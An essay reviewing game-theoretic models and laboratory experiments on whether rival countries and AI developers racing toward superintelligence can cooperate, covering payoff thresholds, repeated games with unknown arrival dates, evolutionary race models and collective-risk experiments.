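The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value of d and a coordination game above it. Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival, because a country that holds back alone faces the same danger and is certain to lose the race. Ash claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%, but that is roughly right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The crossover falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

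The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, because a country can't lose a race to a rival that isn't racing. The loser's ruin is a large part of the case for racing, but it can't turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that a country needs more trust in its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10%, losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and doom is 19 times as bad as losing. A country should then hold back if it is at least 47% confident that its rival will. If losing is twice as bad and doom is unchanged, the figure rises to 57%.

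The best replies in the comments are about how much winning is worth. One reader pointed out that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own ends. Building superintelligence quickly could also let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author answered that government officials aren't thinking about life extension, though heads of laboratories might be. The reader expected officials to start thinking about it around the time they start taking extinction seriously. If so, their estimates of V (the value of winning) and D (the badness of doom) would rise together, and the crossover might stay high.

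The same reader doubted that losing would be so terrible, because a rival that shared many of one's values would probably produce a decent future. The author agreed. A milder loss doesn't move the crossover, but if the danger is very small, both countries may prefer a race to a joint pause.

Another exchange raised the possibility that the loser's AI is dangerous too. The basic model includes only the winner's mistakes. Suppose each country that races adds an independent 10% chance of doom. If two countries race, the total chance is 19%, and if one drops out, it falls to 10%. If doom is more than ten times as bad as winning is good, holding back is then better even against a rival that is certain to race. The case for holding back therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a second, slower project would be, which nobody knows.

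The two countries also have to agree, at least roughly, about the danger. If doom is 19 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 5%. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, even if it trusts an American promise not to race, and Washington's best reply is to race as well.

Other models support the view that the dispute is about payoffs, since their results change with the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, but finds that adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) treats AI development as a tragedy with many players, but only where racing gives each player a higher payoff whatever the others do.

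### A leader and a laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to be ahead. Two countries each choose once, either to race or to pause development and put safety first. The result depends on five quantities:

- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the countries are equal.
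- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of lost control** (C) falls on both countries, whichever of them caused it. It is a multiple of the value of a safe win and has no upper limit.
- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) determines how reliably the more capable country wins.
- The **safety level** is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins.

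Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15% figure after looking at surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a comparably bad outcome.

When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is how much chance affects the result. A country that races alone gets a capability boost of 0.15. If the countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Suppose the winner takes everything and the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from losing control on a scale where winning is worth 1. If C is above about 1.6, a country that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

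Similar calculations for each country and each choice its rival could make give four possible outcomes. The table shows the values of C that lead to each one.

| Situation | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Equal, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
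| Equal, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.6 | never | above 1.6 |

When C is low, both countries race because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In the trust zone, where C is higher, they face a coordination game in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. When C is higher still, each country pauses even if its rival races. A smaller winner's advantage makes every kind of pause easier to reach.

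The remaining outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires a gap between them. With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still wins 62% of the time without taking any risk of its own, so it may prefer to keep pausing. If the United States is the leader, an American pause wouldn't necessarily lead China to pause, even if both governments had the same view of the danger. Greater harm from losing control would lead the laggard to pause too, and in some cases so would a smaller prize for winning.

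The laggard gambles so readily partly because, in the model, its carelessness causes harm only if it wins. As in the August essay, counting the danger from the loser's AI would give the laggard more reason to stop.

Two other features of the model make a pause look better than it might be. When both countries pause, one still wins, in complete safety. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a perfectly careful one, and is little help in judging an agreement never to build superintelligence. The 15% is also both the risk a racer takes and the boost it gets from racing. If the risk is only 1%, the boost shrinks with it, and two equal countries can sustain a pause once C is above about 3.8 (with W at 1 and σ at 0.1). In the August essay, a 1% risk required doom to be 99 times as bad as winning is good. The two scales have different zero points, but much of the gap comes from the assumed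 gain in speed from taking a small risk, which nobody has measured for real AI projects.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite experts' warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government weighs the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of winning the race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. It claims only that a pause can be in a country's own interest.

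### Uncertainty about the winner

Moderate uncertainty widens the range in which pausing is rational. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, racing alone against an equal rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to only 68%, instead of 82%. The country takes the same 15% risk of catastrophe for a smaller gain. A joint pause therefore becomes possible once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.8, down from 1.6, and each country pauses regardless of its rival once the harm reaches 2.2, down from 8.9.

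Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their equations one of the countries always wins, so σ works as uncertainty about which country wins.

Neither meaning concerns the arrival date. Two governments could know when superintelligence would arrive without knowing who would build it, or the reverse. In the model, each country chooses only once, so a distant arrival is equivalent to an imminent one. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work a game in which countries choose repeatedly and arrival becomes more likely over time. They expect that a country in such a game would pause only until it valued getting ahead of its rival more than further safety work.

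## Does an unknown arrival date make cooperation harder?

Real developers and governments, unlike the countries in Roussel and colleagues' model, choose again every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. In the standard theory of such repeated games, two rivals can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they don't know when their dealings will end, but not if they do.

### A known last round and an unknown one

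In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each country gets 8 if both are careful and 7 if both go fast. A country that goes fast alone gets 9, and its careful rival gets 5. If both countries know that they will play exactly ten times, both go fast in the tenth round because nobody can retaliate later. Both can predict this, so they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will affect the tenth, and they go fast in the ninth round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

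Now suppose the game has a fixed chance h of ending after each round, and both countries follow a rule called *grim trigger*, which is to be careful until the other goes fast, then go fast forever. The game lasts 1/h rounds on average, so two careful countries can each expect 8/h in total. A country that goes fast now gets 9 in this round and 7 in every later round, and it can expect (1 − h)/h later rounds. Staying careful is at least as good if 8/h ≥ 9 + 7(1 − h)/h, which simplifies to h ≤ 1/2. The threat therefore keeps both countries careful as long as the game is at least as likely to continue as to end.

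The general result is the *folk theorem*. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of it for patient players. Roughly, any outcome that gives every player more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

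Very little uncertainty about the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. The backward induction argument against cooperation requires the number to be common knowledge: each player must know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (Neyman, 1999) proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge allows cooperation, even if the players almost certainly know the exact number.

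There are two ways cooperation can still unravel when the players don't know which round will be last. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Steven Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the first to Gregory Kavka, who argued in 1983 that the players need only know a latest possible round. This argument has little force here because nobody can name a year by which superintelligence must have arrived. The second, from Becker and Cudd, doesn't require a latest possible round, only that the chance of continuing eventually becomes small and stays small, and that both players know when this happens.

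That second argument matters for AI because many forecasters expect the hazard rate to rise. Suppose two countries know that the chance of the game ending is 10% a year until 2030 and 60% a year from then on. From 2030 the threat of retaliation is too weak, because 60% is above the limit of one half, so both will go fast. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in 2029, so both will go fast then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. But the argument works only if both countries agree on the year and each knows that the other agrees. Current forecasts differ too much for that. The disagreement removes the proof that cooperation must fail, but it doesn't give the countries a reason to cooperate.

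### When the last round is also the prize

A race to superintelligence differs from an ordinary repeated game in that the last round is worth more than the others, because it decides who wins. A country that goes fast in that round improves its chance of winning, and its rival may never get to retaliate. Since nobody knows which round will be the last, countries are tempted to go fast in every round.

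Abraham and colleagues built this into their model of AGI. In their one-shot game, described in the first section, a country that goes fast alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where A is the value of arriving first, B is the value of arriving second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a fast one, and c is the shared cost. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.6 − c. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, because the country gains 0.6, but a coordination game if c is 2, because it loses 0.4.

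In the repeated game, AGI arrives in each round with probability h. (The study uses p for the chance that AGI does *not* arrive, so h = 1 − p.) If AGI arrives, the countries receive the one-shot payoffs and the game ends. If it doesn't, each country receives an interim return from its progress so far, and they play again. The interim return depends on both countries' speeds:

- **C** is what each country gets if both are careful.
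- **D** is what each gets if both go fast.
- **F** is what a country gets if it goes fast while its rival is careful.
- **E** is what a country gets if it is careful while its rival goes fast.

Suppose first that each country chooses a speed at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives, which happens with probability h in each round. Let u be a country's expected payoff when AGI arrives, v its return in each round without AGI, and q its expected total payoff. Then q = hu + (1 − h)(v + q), which gives q = u + v(1 − h)/h, where (1 − h)/h is the average number of rounds without AGI before it arrives.

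Against a careful rival, going fast changes u by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c and changes v by F − C. Care is the better reply, and mutual restraint can hold, if

h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The bracket is the net gain from being fast when AGI arrives, and h/(1 − h) is the odds that it arrives in a given round. The right-hand side is what a country gives up by going fast in each round when AGI doesn't arrive.

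### When a near date helps and when it hurts

Two examples based on this inequality show that a near date can have opposite effects. They are not from the study, and their numbers are invented.

In the first case, c is 1 and C − F is 0.1, so the prize outweighs the shared danger, but care is slightly more beneficial in the meantime. The condition becomes 0.6 × h/(1 − h) < 0.1, which requires h to be below 1/7, or about 14%. Restraint therefore holds only if AGI is more than seven rounds away on average. If AGI is nearer, the prize outweighs the benefits of care in the few rounds expected before it arrives.

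In the second case, c is 2 and C − F is −0.1, so the danger outweighs the prize but going fast earns more until AGI arrives. The condition becomes −0.4 × h/(1 − h) < −0.1, which means h/(1 − h) must be above 1/4 and h must be above 1/5. Restraint now holds only if AGI is less than five rounds away on average. If AGI is further away, a country would rather go fast and collect the extra revenue.

| | Care pays better in the meantime (C − F = 0.1) | Speed pays better in the meantime (C − F = −0.1) |
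|---|---|---|
| Prize outweighs danger (c = 1) | Restraint if h is below 1/7 | Never |
| Danger outweighs prize (c = 2) | Always | Restraint if h is above 1/5 |

Abraham and colleagues list a distant date among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That follows from their inequality only when being careful is more profitable in the meantime. It might be, if a fast programme spends more on computing power than it can earn back, or if accidents drive customers away. But a company that releases better models sooner usually wins customers, which puts it in the right-hand column. A distant date never helps there, because a careful company forgoes revenue for longer.

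So far the results depend on how near the date is, not on uncertainty about it. With fixed speeds, the game is worth u plus v for each quiet round, so only the average number of quiet rounds matters. In the first case, restraint requires an average of more than six. Two countries that knew AGI would arrive after exactly seven quiet rounds would behave the same way as two that faced a hazard rate of 12.5%, which also gives an average of seven.

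The average wait can differ a lot from what the coming year's risk suggests. The government in the second section that split its belief evenly between a 50% and a 5% annual chance saw a 27.5% chance of arrival in the next year, almost twice the 14% limit. But its average wait was 11 years, mostly because of the slow view. That leaves ten quiet years before arrival, so it would still choose care in the first case. A government that expects a long wait on average may therefore be careful for the wrong reason, since it also sees an even chance that AGI is two years away.

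In an ordinary repeated game, as Kuhn's entry explains, it makes little mathematical difference whether the game might end or the players value the future less. But Abraham and colleagues' inequality doesn't change if a country discounts later rounds, because discounting reduces the value of both policies in the same proportion. A higher hazard rate, by contrast, makes the prize more important relative to the interim returns.

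### What retaliation adds

Uncertainty itself starts to matter once countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also work out what happens under grim trigger, when both countries are careful until one goes fast and then both go fast until AGI arrives. With h in place of their 1 − p, restraint holds if

(C − D)(1 − h)/h + c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − D)

The left-hand side is what a country loses when permanent racing replaces careful development, which is the difference in interim returns over all the rounds before AGI arrives, plus the shared danger. The right-hand side is what it gains by moving first, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round, or one round of the return from going fast alone if it doesn't.

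If going fast earns the same interim return whether or not the rival is fast, so that D equals F, then with retaliation restraint holds in the first case when h is below about 66%, instead of 14%, and in the second when h is above about 5%, instead of 20%. Retaliation makes this much difference because a country that breaks the agreement keeps its advantage for only one round, instead of until the race ends.

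A "round" here is the time a rival takes to notice and respond. If the annual chance of arrival is 20% and the rival takes a year, the cheater has a 20% chance of reaching AGI before the rival responds. If the rival takes less than a month, the chance is under 2%.

When countries can retaliate, an unknown arrival date can make cooperation easier than a known one. In the model, only the countries' speeds in the arrival round affect who wins and how dangerous the result is. If both countries knew which round that was, then in the first case both would go fast in it, because doing so gains 0.6 against a careful rival and 1.6 against a fast one, and nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then be certain to bear the shared danger. If they don't know the date, they can both stay careful throughout, because a country that cheats will probably face retaliation before superintelligence arrives.

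In the second case, if the countries knew the date, both could go fast while it was safe and be careful in the last round. Once the danger outweighs the prize, each country does best by being careful if the other is. If they don't know the date, they have to give up some revenue in every round to be safe in the last one, and they won't do that if the date is remote enough. An unknown date therefore makes cooperation harder for rivals who already have good reason to be careful, though it helps those who would otherwise cheat at the end.

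One weakness of grim trigger is that, after a breach, both countries would be better off making a new agreement than racing forever. A country that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the first agreement. The punishment must also take effect before AGI arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) avoids part of this problem by treating danger as a continuing hazard that both firms share whenever capability outruns safety. It finds that the threat of racing later can support pacing now.

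### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that the arrival date doesn't depend on how fast countries race, and that earlier work doesn't improve a country's chance of winning. A country that has raced for ten years is no more likely to win than one that starts racing in the arrival round, although real advantages in chips, data and research build up over time. The second assumption may understate the gain from cheating, since a real cheat keeps some of its lead after its rival responds.

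*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the arrival date depends on the developers' choices. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months. The extra time lets safety research accumulate, and the chance of catastrophe along the way falls from 75% to about 4%.

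At racing speed, if all three laboratories took one more month, their chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%. Each refuses the extra month mainly because it wants to finish first. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it causes together account for less than a tenth of the pressure to go that fast. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that pace. The results therefore show how large the effect of competition could be if the scenario is right, but they aren't independent evidence that it is.

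Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries hold the same belief about h. In the first case without retaliation, restraint requires h to be below 14%. If Washington puts h at 10% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington is willing to be careful but Beijing isn't, and once Beijing goes fast, Washington will too. In the second case, restraint requires h to be above 20%, so if Washington puts h at 10%, it will go fast even if Beijing puts it at 30%. In both cases, disagreement narrows the range in which restraint can hold. In the first case, a country that privately discovered AGI was close would also have good reason to hide it, since the news would make its rival speed up.

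The third main limit is that the model has only two players. With more players, restraint by all of them depends on the one with the most to gain from breaking it.

### Near and distant races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to model a race for "AI supremacy" in some domain. In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race to complete the necessary steps. Developers imitate whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best replies, and the model tracks which strategies spread through the population as a result.

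A careful developer pays a safety cost of 1 in each round and moves at speed 1. A reckless one pays nothing and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main examples, so it finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds. In each round the two developers divide a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split equally if they tie. A developer that is always reckless has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains, and one that is reckless half the time has half that risk. In each round, a monitor may also catch a reckless developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

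Each developer is always careful, always reckless, or reciprocal. Reciprocal developers start carefully and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

The number of steps in the race determines which rewards matter. The prize is worth 100 units per step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the market rewards, but only 0.01 units per step in a race of a million steps, which is too little to matter much. Han and colleagues call these the early and late regimes.

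In a near race, the thresholds follow from the prize alone. In units of the prize divided by the number of steps, two careful developers gain an average of 0.5 each per round. A careful developer gains nothing against a reckless one, which gains (1 − r)s, where s is its speed. Two reckless developers gain (1 − r)s/2 each. Developers therefore do better if all are careful than if all are reckless when 0.5 > (1 − r)s/2, or r > 1 − 1/s. But care spreads more readily than recklessness only if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two, which requires 0.5 > (1 − r)(s + s/2), or r > 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r lies between them, recklessness spreads even though everyone would be better off without it.

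The next table compares this with a very long race in which nobody monitors safety. The figures for the long race use Han and colleagues' payoffs with the same values for speed, market and safety cost.

| Disaster risk above which... | Near race | Distant race |
|---|---|---|
| everyone is better off if all are careful | 33% | 50% |
| reciprocating developers outcompete reckless ones | 78% | 25% |
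| always-careful developers outcompete reckless ones | 78% | 64% |

Reciprocity accounts for most of the difference. In a near race, a developer that starts carefully against a reckless one falls behind in the first round. It can then copy its opponent to avoid falling further behind, but it can't catch up, and it loses the whole prize. In a distant race, the careful developer loses almost nothing in the first round, and the reckless one has no advantage after that. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier version of the work, concludes that reciprocity is enough to keep a distant race safe even when monitoring is hard, but that a near race needs outside incentives. It also warns that announcing AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions. Talk of a near date could therefore do harm even if it didn't change how much each side trusts the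 other.

The revised version also finds that if the disaster risk in an unmonitored distant race is between 25% and 50%, reciprocity keeps developers careful even though they would earn more on average if all were reckless. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a distant race. That advice does not apply to superintelligence, because a developer in the basic model loses only its own winnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that spread to the other racers and found the same thresholds in a near race, but even these disasters destroy nothing outside the race. If a disaster could kill people who weren't competing, much less risk would be worth taking.

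Han and colleagues conclude that whether the arrival date is near or distant is crucial, but the exact date isn't. However, their model fixes the number of steps, and its developers never reason backwards from the end because they only follow rules and copy what succeeds. The model therefore tests the effect of distance more than the effect of not knowing the date. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a later version with a random ending. After each round, there is a fixed probability ω that another is needed, so the race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, and 1 − ω serves as the hazard rate.

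*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the race model to developers that differ from one another and compete within networks. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds rewards for safe conduct and penalties for unsafe conduct. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer in a short race can suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk. Before setting a penalty, a regulator would therefore need to know how close the race is to ending and how dangerous it is to rush.

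*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), the newest extension, adds to the original model a strategy of starting recklessly and then copying the opponent. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round. When recklessness carries a maximum risk of 10%, constant recklessness does best. At 60%, the new strategy does best, and at 90%, starting carefully and then reciprocating does best. These results assume that developers reliably imitate success. To match the choices of people who played the race in an accompanying experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume much weaker imitation and more random behaviour. Under those assumptions, no strategy is so clearly dominant.

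## How do people cooperate when the deadline or the danger point is unknown?

Cooperation is one of many equilibria in a repeated game, so we can't tell from theory alone which one people will reach. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence, at least for small groups and small sums. Most of them model climate negotiations, but the same problem arises whenever a group has to do enough before time runs out and each member would rather the others did it.

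### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. Six players start with €40 each and play ten rounds, putting €0, €2 or €4 each into a common fund every round. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

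When the chance of losing the remaining money is 90%, this is a coordination game. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth is certain to keep €20 by doing the same. Giving nothing would leave that player a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. But if nobody else gives, one player can't reach the €120 target alone and does best by giving nothing.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half the groups reached the target, even when the risk of loss was 90%. Many of the others fell just short. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call this the worst possible outcome because the players had paid and still faced the loss.

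### An unknown deadline

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) varied what players knew about when the game would end. They recruited university students in Brussels and did not mention the climate. Each group of six had 40 units per player, a target of 120 units and a 90% risk of losing everything if it fell short. All players knew the game would last ten rounds on average.

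| Uncertainty about the end | When the game ended | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | After round 10 | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Low | After round 8 or any later round, with a 1 in 3 chance each time | 14 | A similar share |
| High | After round 6 or any later round, with a 1 in 5 chance each time | 15 | A smaller share |

Groups that knew the deadline gave about 12 units a round, just enough to finish on time. At that pace, a group with an uncertain deadline would run out of time in 56% of cases with low uncertainty and 59% with high. Players seem to have understood this, because they gave more in the first five rounds when uncertainty was greater.

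When uncertainty was high, players didn't give enough. To be sure of reaching the target by round 6, each player had to give an average of 3.3 units a round, close to the maximum of 4. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to give so much so early without knowing whether the others would. But each version had only 12 to 15 groups, so some of the drop in success could be due to chance.

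Giving also became less equal when the deadline was uncertain. In successful groups, fewer players gave exactly the fair share of 20 units. More players gave less than that, and others made up the difference. Some players may have planned for a short game and others for a long one.

Successful groups with an uncertain deadline also reciprocated. Their members tended to give 4 after the others had given a lot and nothing after the others had given little. Players who knew the deadline mostly ignored what the others had just done when deciding how much to give. Reciprocity may have helped groups succeed, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to reciprocate, so it may instead have been easier to reciprocate in groups that were already doing well.

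Evolutionary models help explain why the deadline matters. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated games with a fixed number of rounds. When the risk was high, most players ended up giving nothing in the first half and their full fair share in the second. Waiting lets a player see what the others have given before contributing, but it is risky if the game might end early.

Contributing over several rounds can still help people cooperate. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) starts from an idea by the economist Thomas Schelling. If two parties each promise the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other pays, both will be tempted to cheat. If they split the payment into many small ones, each can test the other while risking little money. In the paper's simulations, extra rounds made success more likely, especially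 at intermediate risks. But when failure meant certain loss, players in a two-round game were twice as likely to contribute in the second round as in the first.

### An unknown danger point

Cooperation suffers more when people don't know how much they must do to avoid the danger. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, predicted that countries could coordinate to avoid a known climate threshold if avoiding it was worth enough to them, but that coordination would typically collapse if they didn't know where the threshold was.

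Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how the degree of uncertainty about the danger point affects cooperation. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group and another €20 that they couldn't spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before the single round of play, players proposed a group target and made personal pledges, none of them binding.

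The threshold averaged 150 chips, so cheap chips alone weren't enough. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, that chip saves the buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1/w, which is worth €15/w. The chip is therefore worth buying only if 15/w is at least 0.95, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide.

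Within that limit, the players are in a coordination game, because each does best by paying a full share if the others do. Beyond it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, with a threshold between 100 and 200, each player would end up with €30 if everyone bought every chip and €16 if nobody bought any. But each player gains by letting the others buy the expensive chips.

| Threshold | What one more expensive chip saves its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
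|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the others with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results changed sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. Pledges also lost their value when the threshold was uncertain. Players then mostly used them to get others to contribute, whereas players who knew the threshold mostly used them to show what they intended to do.

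By contrast, the earlier experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that not knowing how large the loss would be did not affect cooperation. Two governments may therefore be able to cooperate while unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as both expect it to be very bad and know roughly what would cause it.

Experiments with a single round may exaggerate the problem. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, with $40 each. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In two further versions, the range unexpectedly narrowed in round 6, as it might if scientists detected an early warning of a tipping point.

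| What players knew about the target | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 in round 6 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 in round 6 | 61% |

The vague warning didn't help. The precise one led groups to give significantly more in the second half, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42% to 61% could have been chance. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% risk. Another $2 from each player would have removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups gave enough.

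Abou Chakra and Traulsen found a similar effect in their simulations. When the risk of loss was high, groups reached a fixed target 95% of the time, but their success rate fell to 80% when the target varied somewhat and to 50% when it varied more.

An unknown deadline is easier to handle than an unknown threshold because a group can protect itself by acting sooner. In the Brussels experiment, 120 units were always enough, and giving them early cost no more than giving them late. A group that doesn't know the threshold has to give more to be safe, and each extra contribution probably makes no difference.

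### Racing in the laboratory

None of these games had a winner, so Fernández Domingos and Han added one in the experiment that accompanied their race model. They paired people online, told them they were companies competing for technological supremacy, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. As in the model, unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and the race could end at random after any round from the fifth on. Unsafe development also paid more in every round.

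Whoever was ahead at the end of the race won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen the unsafe option could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen that option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%.

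Choosing the unsafe option more than half the time looks reckless when the maximum risk of losing the prize is 90%, but each player is tempted to take a very small risk because that is enough to break a tie. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each. A player who is unsafe just once against a rival who is always safe can expect about 99, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of losing it. The rival then has a reason to respond.

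The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and neither did a player's general appetite for risk, although these were the two effects Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted.

The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence that being behind leads players to take risks is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to take a risk, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just taken a risk showed no tendency to become safer when ahead. The experiment also can't show how an unknown end affects people's choices, because every pair faced the same rule for ending the race.

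In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the models' rate of choosing unsafe development ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56% for people. Each model kept to a fairly narrow range of behaviour, while people varied widely. A government that used language models to simulate a race could therefore get very different answers depending on which model it chose. It also isn't clear how well the models understood the race. A different model that the researchers tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

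### From students to AI developers

The players in these experiments were mostly students or online volunteers, and they risked a few pounds or euros. Governments and companies have far more at stake and more time to think, but they also answer to voters and shareholders. It is unclear whether these differences would make them more or less cooperative.

The Brussels result, that people act earlier when they don't know the deadline, depends on conditions that AI developers don't face. The students in the experiment knew the exact odds of the game ending, while forecasters disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. The students also couldn't make the game end sooner, whereas faster AI development can make superintelligence arrive sooner. Most importantly, a student who gave early lost nothing compared with one who gave late, but a developer that slows down early loses revenue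 for longer and falls further behind its rivals.

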